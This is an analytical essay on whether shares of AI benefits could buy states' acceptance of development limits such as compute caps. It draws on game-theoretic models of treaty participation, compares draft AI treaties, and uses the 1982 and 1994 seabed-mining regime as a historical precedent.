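# Can promised shares of benefits buy state participation in AI development limits?

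## What it means to buy a state's acceptance of a limit

In international agreements, benefit sharing means giving other states part of the money, technology, access or decision-making power that an activity yields. States have promised it in treaties on deep-seabed minerals and genetic resources, and researchers have suggested it for artificial intelligence since about 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raised the possibility that access to frontier systems could persuade states to join a governance regime. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) found the same inducement in older security regimes. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports its members' peaceful nuclear work, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry.

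Promised shares of benefits matter most when an agreement includes a development limit, a binding restriction on building AI systems such as a cap on training compute, a ban on a capability or a pause. A state that accepts a limit gives something up, and no higher authority can make it agree.

Suppose a treaty bars its members from training any AI system with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps developers count to measure computing work. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals regulate by a threshold of this kind, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. In return for signing, the treaty promises a country 1% of the yearly returns from the AI that remains permitted. The country gives up its freedom of action on the first day but receives the money later, if at all.

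### Joining, complying and merely agreeing on a standard

Participation means joining an agreement and taking on its obligations, while compliance means keeping them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) analyzes the two decisions separately in a model of an AI pause between two rival powers. In its illustrative numbers, a country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the rival never responds. A government deciding whether to join compares 2.5 with 1.0, and will accept monitoring only if the burden is smaller than the difference. A government deciding whether to cheat compares 2.5 with the chance of getting 3.2 and the risk of falling back to 1.0 if the rival detects it. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Inspections can provide that deterrent, but they don't constrain a country that never signed. A promised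 share of benefits mainly encourages states to join, although the threat of withholding it can also discourage cheating.

The economist Scott Barrett considers participation harder to secure than compliance. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he argues that an agreement that can stop its members from leaving can easily stop their smaller violations, because the worst credible breach by a member is to behave exactly as it would outside the treaty.

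A limit also differs from a standard. If governments agree on a common format for safety test reports, each wants to use the format the others use, so none has to be paid to adopt it. This is a coordination game. A compute cap is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by exceeding the cap whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all exceed it than if all comply. Barrett complains that people routinely confuse the two kinds of game and conclude that cooperation is easy.

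The confusion makes membership lists misleading. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) points out that China, India and the other developing countries joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, only because it did not require them to cut emissions. Russia joined with a surplus of emission permits. Neither case shows a state accepting a restriction in exchange for payment.

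### The joining condition

A self-interested state joins if the promise is worth at least what it gives up:

p × s × V ≥ F

V is the total yearly return from permitted AI, s is the state's share of it, and p is the chance that the money arrives, discounted for delay. F is what the state gives up each year, minus any safety gain that depends on its joining.

If V is $100 billion a year, a 1% share promises the state $1 billion a year. If payments start in ten years and the discount rate is 5%, each promised dollar a year is worth about 61 cents a year starting now. If the state also thinks there is a 50% chance of payment, p is about 0.307, and the share is worth about $307 million a year starting now.

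A state with no AI programme gives up little beyond an option it might never have used, so $307 million covers its loss. A state that values its programme at $2 billion a year would lose about $1.7 billion a year by signing, and would need a share of roughly 6.5% to break even. If payment were certain and immediate, 2% would be enough, so over two-thirds of the 6.5% compensates for delay and doubt. The treaty cannot raise shares freely, because one percent for each of some 190 countries already adds up to more than 100%, and a tighter limit may shrink V.

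A side payment is a transfer that leaves a state no worse off for joining. How large it must be depends heavily on the safety term in F. Suppose the state with the $2 billion programme values the treaty's reduction in catastrophic risk at $1.8 billion a year. If the treaty would collapse without that state, its net sacrifice from joining is only $200 million, and the 1% share is enough. If the other members would respect the cap anyway, the state gets the same safety without joining, so the share has to cover the whole $2 billion. A state that stays out in the second case is free riding, which means enjoying what an agreement produces without accepting its burdens.

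A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out of an agreement, and models of AI agreements tend to assume that this is bad. In Gan's two-country game, a refusal means a full race, so the entire safety gain counts as a reason to join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states, and finds that each does best to pause if the perceived harm from losing control of a superintelligent system is great enough. F is then negative, so neither state needs to be paid. When the perceived harm is smaller, the leader in this model may pause while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

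A two-player model is a fair simplification for the frontier states, which host the developers of the most capable AI systems and are at present chiefly the United States and China. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes those two the first members of its governing council for much the same reason. The model fits most other countries poorly because their refusal would probably not restart the race, so they would still get most of the safety that the frontier states produce even if they refused.

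### How many states join, and what transfers add

The problem changes when many countries are involved. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty, so members must find it in their own interest to stay. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries can sustain full cooperation on those terms. In the simplest version of the model, a country that cooperates bears a cost c and brings a benefit d to every country, member or not.

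Suppose there are 200 countries. Each country that cooperates gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d = 1, and gives up c = 9.5 to do so. If all cooperated, each would be 190.5 better off. But a country acting alone gives up 9.5 and gets 1 back, so none will act alone. A treaty of ten countries is stable. Each member receives 10 and gives up 9.5, for a gain of 0.5. If one left, the remaining nine would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would receive nothing. An eleventh country has no such reason to join, because the ten will continue without it and it already receives 10 without giving anything up. The treaty therefore stays at ten members and captures about 5% of the possible gain.

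If c rises to 199.5, all 200 countries can keep cooperating, because a single departure would make the effort pointless for the rest, but each gains only 0.5. This illustrates Barrett's general result that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gains are small. When cooperation is very valuable, members cannot credibly threaten to abandon it over one defector.

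Members of a coalition might try to pay other states to join. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) separates two conditions that "better off" can conflate. A coalition is profitable if each member does better than it would with no cooperation at all. It is stable if no member would do better by leaving while the others continue, and if no outsider wants to enter. Side payments can make a coalition profitable by compensating a country that would otherwise lose from the deal, but stability is harder to secure.

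The ten-country treaty shows why. Joining leaves an eleventh country 8.5 worse off, but its effort brings the ten members 10 in total. They can pay it 8.5 and keep 1.5, so the transfer finances itself, and each original member now gets 0.65. But any of them could leave and collect 10 as a free rider, because the ten remaining countries would be enough to sustain the old treaty. The enlarged coalition survives only if the members paying the transfer have bound themselves to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, proved more generally that self-financed transfers can increase the number of signatories, even until every country cooperates, but that expansion requires some form of commitment.

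Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result follows almost trivially once the model assumes commitment, and that commitment does not belong in a theory of self-enforcing treaties. The objection seems right as theory. In practice, it shifts attention to what could provide the commitment, such as money already in escrow or a domestic law that is awkward to repeal.

The outlook is better when countries differ. Sælen (2016), in *Side-payments*, reviewed the models and found broad though not unanimous agreement that transfers enlarge coalitions among unlike countries and do almost nothing among identical ones. Sælen's own simulation, fitted to real emissions and incomes, suggests that one or two large emitters could pay other countries to join a climate club covering a substantial share of world emissions, provided the global benefits of cuts are at least about three times their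 cost. The payments would total tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The simulation assumes compliance, which is a strong assumption because donors can also free ride on one another's payments. Barrett saw this happen in the ozone regime, where side payments turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut emissions into the problem of getting them to pay poor ones.

Another way to raise membership is to attach an excludable benefit, one that members can withhold from states that do not join or comply. Revenue and access to AI systems can be withheld in this way, but lower catastrophic risk cannot. Carraro and Siniscalco propose this linkage for environmental treaties, with cooperation on technology as the excludable benefit, and Barrett credits the World Trade Organization's hold on its members to trade terms that it can deny to outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco also note that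 a technological advantage shrinks as more countries share it, so existing members may come to prefer not to admit others. Those providing the benefit can also withhold it from members who have kept their side of the deal.

### Why a promise paid later invites renegotiation

The state in the opening example fulfills its side of the deal first. It forgoes training runs, its engineers emigrate or change fields, and its chips age. The payer fulfills its side ten years later, when it has already received a decade of restraint that nobody can take back.

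Suppose the state with the $2 billion programme held out for its 6.5%, worth $6.5 billion a year once payments begin. After ten years without frontier work, restarting might be worth only $300 million a year to it. The payers can now offer 1%, or $1 billion, and the state still does better to accept than to leave. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it has a long history in foreign investment. A mining company has a strong bargaining position until it sinks the shaft. The host government can then raise taxes, because the shaft cannot move. A state that foresees this will assign a lower p when it signs, perhaps so low that no affordable share is enough.

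AI also makes it uncertain who will be rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that a deal to share benefits is attractive while nobody knows who will win, but that the winner then has no incentive to honour it. The winner may also have become too powerful for the others to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how such a state could make its promises believable, and suggests that mechanisms built into a multilateral agreement may be stronger than unilateral ones.

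The restricted state keeps some leverage because the deal depends on its continued restraint each year. If it could restart its programme quickly, the donors would have to keep paying. Instalments tied to each year of restraint therefore protect it better than a distant lump sum. But a recipient that breaks the deal loses its future payments, as Sælen notes in summarising earlier work by Finus, whereas a donor that breaks it saves money.

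Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that when states care a great deal about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each state has more reason to hold out for better terms. Long horizons therefore do not clearly help either, since a permanent percentage of AI returns is a term worth holding out over.

A treaty's text is therefore weak evidence of what it bought. Testing a past bargain requires knowing who bore the limit and whether they stopped doing anything they would otherwise have done. It also requires knowing which states were promised the share, since they may have had nothing to give up. Other evidence needed is how much anyone actually paid, and whether they paid before or after the other side had performed. Finally, the test should cover how much of the restricted activity outsiders continued and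 how much of the benefit from members' restraint they kept.

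## What AI governance proposals promise in return for limits

No international limit on AI development is in force, so nobody can yet check whether a promised share of benefits persuaded a state to accept one. The proposals can still be compared by their terms. Most specify clearly what a state would give up, but are vague about what it would receive, who would provide it and who would qualify.

### What a state could receive

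*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits by the stage of AI production they come from. A frontier state can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems, through an online service or by publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. Or it can share the proceeds, as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

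A state has less reason to accept limits in exchange for benefits it could get anyway. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant because markets already spread AI widely. In early 2025, sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18. That was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly and free models were nearly as good as the best commercial ones. The cheaper ordinary access becomes, the less a government will give up to get it. Benefits that markets do not supply, such as large amounts of computing power or systems too dangerous to sell openly, would keep their bargaining value, but frontier states will be most reluctant to share them.

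Money is more flexible, since the recipient can spend it on anything. But it depends on donors who have often failed to pay. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD members exceeded that figure in 2023. A government using this record to estimate p, the chance that a promised share arrives, would choose a low number.

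The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, specifies who would pay and when. AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. But states would not have to accept limits in return, and the companies may regret their pledge once they are rich. OpenAI started with a related structure, in which investor returns above a cap would go to a non-profit, and later moved to abandon it to attract investment.

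### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing, in a narrow sense, makes a country better off without much changing its power relative to the provider, as with a cash transfer, a new vaccine or monitored use of a model. Power sharing would change that balance, for example by giving the country model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over which systems the provider may deploy. The line between the two is blurred, because a very large, irrevocable payment also confers power.

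A country with no frontier AI programme might accept benefits alone. China probably would not if the deal required it to stop building its most advanced systems while the United States continued, because the United States could keep the technology and stop sharing the benefits. China would have little protection unless it held something the United States could not take back, such as model weights already delivered, or had a right to block US decisions.

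Providers, unlike recipients, prefer benefits they can revoke. They can cut off an online service within hours if the recipient cheats, but they can never recall published model weights. Revocable benefits therefore make a limit easier to enforce but give less reassurance to the state that accepts it. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that has planned around promised benefits may be more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them, and that powerful states could threaten withdrawal to coerce it on other matters.

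### What the drafts say

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) centers on a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests the same limit for everyone except one international laboratory, which would have a monopoly on advanced AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets its main cap at 10^24.

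The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team has proposed an agreement that gives the United States and China the first seats on its council, and has explained how the agreement would attract countries that have not joined.

| Proposal | Limit | Benefit | Provider | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
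| Miotti | No systems above 10^24 operations and no human-level AI | Benefits of safe AI | All parties, through measures still to be agreed | Everyone in the world |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No training above 10^24 outside the joint laboratory | Scientific results, and later profits | The laboratory, through a mechanism still to be created | Signatories |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | No training above 10^24, and no further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Permission to buy AI chips, and help with safe uses | Chip-producing members and voluntary donors | Members |
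| MIRI Technical Governance Team | A halt to superintelligence development | Supervised computing power, technical assistance and cost sharing | The coalition, especially its wealthier members | Members, with extra help for poorer ones |

None of these four benefit provisions sets an amount, obliges a particular state to pay or names an event that starts the payments.

Miotti's benefit article is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" that would spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. It guarantees signatories no minimum benefit in return for accepting the cap, and a government could negotiate for years without agreeing to any measure and still plausibly claim to have kept its word. Because the benefits are meant for the whole world, a state that refused the cap would have the same claim to them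 as one that accepted it. The cap, however, applies from the start, and Miotti expects it to fall over time as better algorithms get more out of each operation.

The *Tentative Draft* requires members to pay for the agency that inspects them, on a scale derived from the UN's, but help with beneficial uses of AI comes from contributions that they merely "have the option of making". The draft is much more definite about hardware, presuming approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales to outsiders.

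The proposal also sets definite voting rules, which are firmer, at least on paper, than its commitments to share money. Every member has one vote in the conference that adopts the budget. The executive council decides most matters by simple majority. Elected states hold ten of its fifteen seats, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the rest.

The cap would also affect countries that are not now at the frontier. The *Tentative Draft* rates Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second and prices 16 of them at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 1,000 chips would cost around $31 million. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about a month. They would take about seven hours to pass 10^22, the level above which the agency must receive advance notice and can refuse permission. Many countries without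 a leading AI company could afford a project of that size, so they would still give something up by joining.

Hausenloy and colleagues reserve the benefits for signatories. They expect the joint laboratory to begin with narrow scientific tools and to produce medical advances, which it could share with an additional country at almost no cost. This makes the promise cheap to keep but the benefit hard to withhold, since a cure known to doctors in a hundred member countries will not stay secret from the rest. Profits from general-purpose systems would be easier to reserve for members, but would come later. To protect the laboratory's work, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research, so most signatories would not see inside the laboratory. They do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

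Other proposals depend more on trade. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets minimum standards. States would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries chips. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposes that members regulate AI safety at home, commit to keeping high-risk models from spreading to non-members, and share AI's benefits to offset the burden of the rules. He modelled the idea on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began offering civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

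A country could also own part of the project. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have examined Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for international AI development. Its members' votes depended on their investment shares. Nick Bostrom has proposed opening AI companies to investors from around the world. A shareholder has a clearer legal claim to profits than the beneficiary of a treaty clause. But ownership would mostly suit countries that could already afford shares, unless someone gave the shares away as a side payment.

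### Why proposers expect states to accept

Dennis and colleagues expect that a country with a young AI industry may avoid an agreement for fear of holding that industry back, and that making access to benefits conditional on membership would give it a reason to join. Sharing could also reduce what states lose by falling behind in a technology race, so that fewer feel they have to compete. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that both arguments assume the recipient believes the promise.

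The MIRI team's proposal relies less on belief. Its main source of leverage is the supply of chips, which depends on very few companies. American firms design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A coalition that included these countries could offer supervised computing power to members and deny it to others, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It would also block imports of AI services from non-members. As a last resort, it could sabotage or destroy a project that came close to superintelligence.

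In the joining condition, this reduces F, because a state that cannot build advanced AI outside the agreement gives up less by joining. A modest benefit might then be enough. This reduction in F seems to me the most convincing incentive in any of these proposals, but it works only on countries that depend on the coalition's chips, and only once the countries that control those chips have joined. The MIRI team envisages the United States and China joining early.

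 Its case for those two rests on the danger of superintelligence itself, with no share of anything to persuade them.

The same agreement would make the hold-up problem worse. A member that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the others may still act against it if it then races to develop AI. These rules are sensible protection against a government planning to build superintelligence, but they apply equally to a country that leaves because the promised support never came. Letting members halt their programmes without dismantling them would preserve some of their leverage but would be less safe.

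Conditional benefits also face a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It bases this claim on human rights, the luck of birthplace and the shared body of knowledge behind every invention. If individuals hold such a claim, their government's refusal to sign a treaty is a poor reason to deny them a medicine. The objection has less force against withholding chips or council votes, so those may be easier for a coalition to use as inducements.

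### How sharing technology can start a race

Some forms of sharing could make the underlying problem worse. Dennis and colleagues cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who modelled competition over risky technology in 2022 and warned that sharing AI technology can narrow the gap between a leading state and a lagging one. The lagging state then has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

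Sharing training methods can draw a lagging state into the race. Suppose the state values winning at 100 and would have to spend 15 to compete. With a 10% chance of winning, it expects to gain 10, less than it would spend, so it stays out. If the leader then shares its training methods and this raises the chance to 25%, the lagging state expects to gain 25, so it enters.

Before the leader shared its methods, it did not need to offer the laggard anything to stay out of the race. Now it could try to keep the laggard out with a share of the proceeds. If the laggard receives that share whenever it loses, even after racing, the share has to be worth more than 40, because a laggard that races still collects it three times out of four. If the laggard receives the share only when it stays out, anything above 10 is enough. The leader can therefore offer a much smaller share by making it conditional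 on staying out, provided that it can detect a secret programme.

This is a reason against offering the resources used to build AI in return for limits, but many governments want those resources. Dennis and colleagues describe technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology for itself, as one of the main motives for benefit sharing. They also warn that conditions such as a ban on developing competing models could undermine it. A development limit is such a condition, so a government that wants its own AI industry may see little value in computing power it isn't allowed to use to build one.

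Providers could reduce the danger by keeping control of the hardware. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check whether customers are training high-risk models, and that future chips might enforce restrictions themselves, although that idea still needs substantial research. Paying for restraint also gives states a reason to expand their programmes before negotiating if larger programmes earn larger payments, and neither measure would remove that incentive.

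### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government appears to have made the offer these researchers describe, a share of AI's returns in exchange for a development limit. The frontier states have offered other countries help with AI, but for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues point to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which includes "shared benefits" among its principles, and to an American partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI capacity and access in developing countries. They see both as possible ways to win partners. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it presented partly as a way to help developing countries build AI capacity.

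The United States has since rejected international control of AI. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle AI's growth, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Days later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The agreement allows the two frontier states to discuss a limit but does not commit either of them to accept one.

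Finland and Norway led the most prominent call for stronger controls, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories on the launch list were 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission. Many accounts, including *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), instead attribute the call to 22 countries. Neither the United States nor China signed.

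The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, with no obligation to stop. The signatories want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and they want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. They make none of this conditional on accepting a restriction, and they set no cap.

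In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which governments would adopt without being promised benefits in return.

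Talks about a larger bargain could take place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggested as a possible forum for benefit sharing. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). The same report describes a different plan from President Macron of France, who told the General Assembly that no country wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model together. If they succeeded, they would have less need for a share of the benefits from the United States or China, and they would give up more by accepting a cap.

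## Seabed mining: the 1982 bargain and its renegotiation in 1994

Deep seabed mining, unlike AI, provides a record of what happens when governments promise to share benefits. From 1967 to 1982 they negotiated a treaty that would govern mining of the international ocean floor under common rules and share the proceeds among all states. Most of the Western countries whose companies hoped to mine there rejected the terms, and in 1994 governments rewrote them to bring those countries in.

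### From Pardo's speech to Kissinger's offer

The expected wealth lay in manganese nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie scattered over the deep ocean floor. The Challenger expedition discovered them in the 1870s, but commercial interest grew only after John Mero published estimates of the Pacific deposits in 1965. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) recounts that his figures led many people to expect profitable mining soon.

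In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly's political committee that a few advanced countries could seize the seabed for weapons and metals. He asked the Assembly to declare the seabed the common heritage of mankind, and proposed an agency that would control all activity there as a trustee for every country. He did not want the UN in charge, because he thought countries able to exploit the seabed would hardly accept a body in which small states had "the same voting power as the United States or the Soviet Union".

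Egede and Charles (2021) note in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* that Pardo overestimated how soon mining would begin. Governments had reason to doubt his estimate at the time. In February 1968 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' value was highly uncertain and likely to remain so for years, if not a decade or two.

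The General Assembly first tried a restriction that offered states nothing in return. In 1969 it resolved, by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions, that states and companies must leave the resources of the international seabed alone until a regime for them existed. Most industrialized states opposed the resolution, and the United States maintained that it was not binding. The countries closest to being able to mine therefore did not consider themselves bound.

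A year later, the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It named the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the Area and declared it the common heritage of mankind. No state could claim any part of the Area. A future treaty would govern mining there and ensure that states shared the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. Egede and Charles describe common heritage as a bundle of principles that also includes peaceful use and care for future generations. Lawyers still disagree about whether the term means humanity owns the seabed in common or only that states must manage it together.

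No state voted against the declaration, partly because it left open who would mine, what they would pay and who would decide. Control was harder to agree on than revenue sharing. President Nixon had proposed in May 1970 a treaty providing for "substantial mineral royalties", chiefly for aid to developing countries. The United States and other industrialized countries wanted an agency that would license companies to mine and have little discretion to refuse. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, wanted an International Seabed Authority in which each state had one vote and which would do all the mining itself through its own company, the Enterprise.

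The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea took up the dispute in 1974. It was still deadlocked two years later, when US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger made two offers. In April 1976 he said the United States could not accept a monopoly for the Authority but could accept the Enterprise as one miner among others. Each company would propose two sites. The Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company would mine the other. Because the company would not know in advance which site it would keep, it would have a reason to survey two good ones.

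The Group of 77 objected that a reserved site was of little use to a company without money or machinery. In September Kissinger therefore offered to agree to provisions for transferring technology and to a way of financing the Enterprise so that it could start mining at about the same time as private firms. The central exchange was that developing countries would give up their demand for an international monopoly, and industrialized countries would help make the Enterprise a real competitor.

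### The terms of Part XI

The conference wrote this exchange into Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it adopted in 1982. Part XI made the Authority responsible for all mining in the Area on behalf of mankind and for sharing the financial benefits equitably, but it did not set any country's share.

Part XI of the 1982 Convention set a production ceiling to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) includes the text among the superseded clauses. The ceiling applied to nickel and limited the other metals in the nodules in proportion. In any year, seabed nickel output could not exceed the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining started, plus 60% of the growth after that. The ceiling would last up to 25 years.

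Suppose trend consumption stood at 600,000 tonnes at the start of those five years and grew by 3% a year. It would reach about 696,000 tonnes in the year before mining and 716,000 in the first year of mining. The first-year ceiling would be the earlier increase of about 96,000 tonnes plus 60% of the latest year's increase of 21,000, or roughly 108,000. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and allowed no single project more than 46,500, so the remaining 70,000 tonnes would have been enough for about one and a half projects of the maximum size. A ceiling this low, promised to protect land-based producers, would also have reduced the revenue that the treaty promised to share with everyone else.

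Companies faced several other obligations:

- **Technology.** If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, a contractor had to make its own available on fair commercial terms. Developing countries that planned to mine a reserved area could invoke the same duty.
- **Payments.** A contractor owed $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract, years before it sold any metal. Once production began, it could choose a royalty of 5% of the metals' value, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower royalty combined with a share of its profits. The annual fee counted towards the royalty.

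The voting rules gave no country a general veto. Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which the Convention called the Authority's supreme organ. A Council of 36 states decided substantive questions by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council.

Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference would consider whether the system had worked. If the conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt changes. The changes would bind every member, including those that had voted against them, once three-quarters had ratified them. They would not affect existing contracts, but a government could not know what rules would apply to its companies' future contracts.

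### Who accepted and who refused

The Reagan administration suspended US participation in the talks in 1981 while it reviewed the draft. It objected to almost every term above, especially the preferential treatment of the Enterprise, the compulsory transfer of technology, the production limits and the review conference. In 1982 the administration returned with 68 pages of proposed amendments. The Group of 77 considered them for two days and refused to negotiate on that basis.

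A group of mostly smaller Western countries, led by Canada, then drafted a compromise. Nandan and colleagues judge that it would have met most of Reagan's stated criteria, including a guaranteed Council seat. The American delegation refused to consider it. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. The Soviet bloc abstained because it thought the interim rules gave Western companies too many mine sites.

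By then, the industrialized countries were building an alternative. The United States and West Germany passed their own seabed mining laws in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. Each law let the government license its own companies and recognize licences issued by the others. France, West Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1982 on how to handle overlapping claims, and eight countries reached a broader understanding in 1984. The laws contained no production ceilings, reserved areas or compulsory technology transfer, but they imposed a levy, at a much lower rate than the Convention's, for a fund that might pass some of the profits to other countries.

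These arrangements gave the states that the treaty most needed a better alternative to joining. A company could look for nodules under an American licence without paying the Authority or sharing its equipment. But its title was less secure, because the Group of 77, the Soviet Union and China denied that national licences were valid. France and Japan hedged by also registering mining ventures under the Convention's interim scheme for early investors, which India and the Soviet Union used too.

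The Convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. By 1989 it had 42, all from developing countries except Iceland's. When Guyana supplied the sixtieth in November 1993, Iceland was still the only industrialized country to have ratified.

The states that joined had almost no seabed mining to give up, so their F in the joining condition was close to zero and even a doubtful share was worth accepting. The treaty restricted industrialized countries' companies and required them to pay. In return, these countries were supposed to gain secure mining rights and an agreed law of the sea, but most of them decided in the 1980s that this was too little. Up to this point, the promised share had not induced any of the main Western mining states to accept the restriction.

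### Why governments reopened the terms

Mining had become a distant prospect, which lowered the value of what both sides were defending. Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s, private investment in nodules had virtually ceased, and state research programmes were shrinking. Nandan and colleagues report that the Group of 77 increasingly accepted that mining was much further off than it had expected, and became more willing to talk. Its chairman, Mumba Kapumpa of Zambia, signalled this willingness openly in September 1989.

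The collapse of the Soviet bloc also weakened the case for a state-run international miner. When the UN General Assembly adopted the new terms in the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), it cited "a growing reliance on market principles" among the changes that had made them necessary.

The most pressing problem was money, because members would have to cover the Authority's running costs until mining revenue could, on a scale based on their contributions to the UN. The 42 countries that had ratified by 1989 together paid only 4% of the UN's budget. If they had to fund the Authority alone, each would owe about 25 times what it would owe if every UN member joined. Part XI also obliged members to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

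In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited about 30 governments to informal talks, including the United States, Britain and Germany, none of which had signed the Convention. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, replied that a wider negotiation would have to lead to "constructive market-oriented results". The participants identified nine difficult issues, which closely resembled the American objections of 1981. They dropped one, the environment, because it was no longer controversial.

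The General Assembly adopted the revised terms on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, after 15 rounds of talks that opened to all countries in 1992. The Group of 77 had sought an assurance that its concessions would bring in the missing countries, so the Agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had accepted it. These had to include at least seven of the states with early seabed investments, five of them developed countries. The concessions therefore depended on participation by mining states as a group, but not by the United States in particular.

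### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The new text is formally an agreement on implementing Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reproduces the full text, including the list of 1982 provisions that "shall not apply".

| Term in 1982 | What happened to it in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Common heritage, ban on national claims, equitable sharing | Kept |
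| Reserved areas | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site gets first refusal on a joint venture there |
| Members' duty to finance a mine for the Enterprise | Deleted |
| Compulsory technology transfer | Deleted, leaving a duty to cooperate if buyers cannot obtain equipment commercially |
| Production ceiling | Deleted, with trade rules against subsidies in its place |
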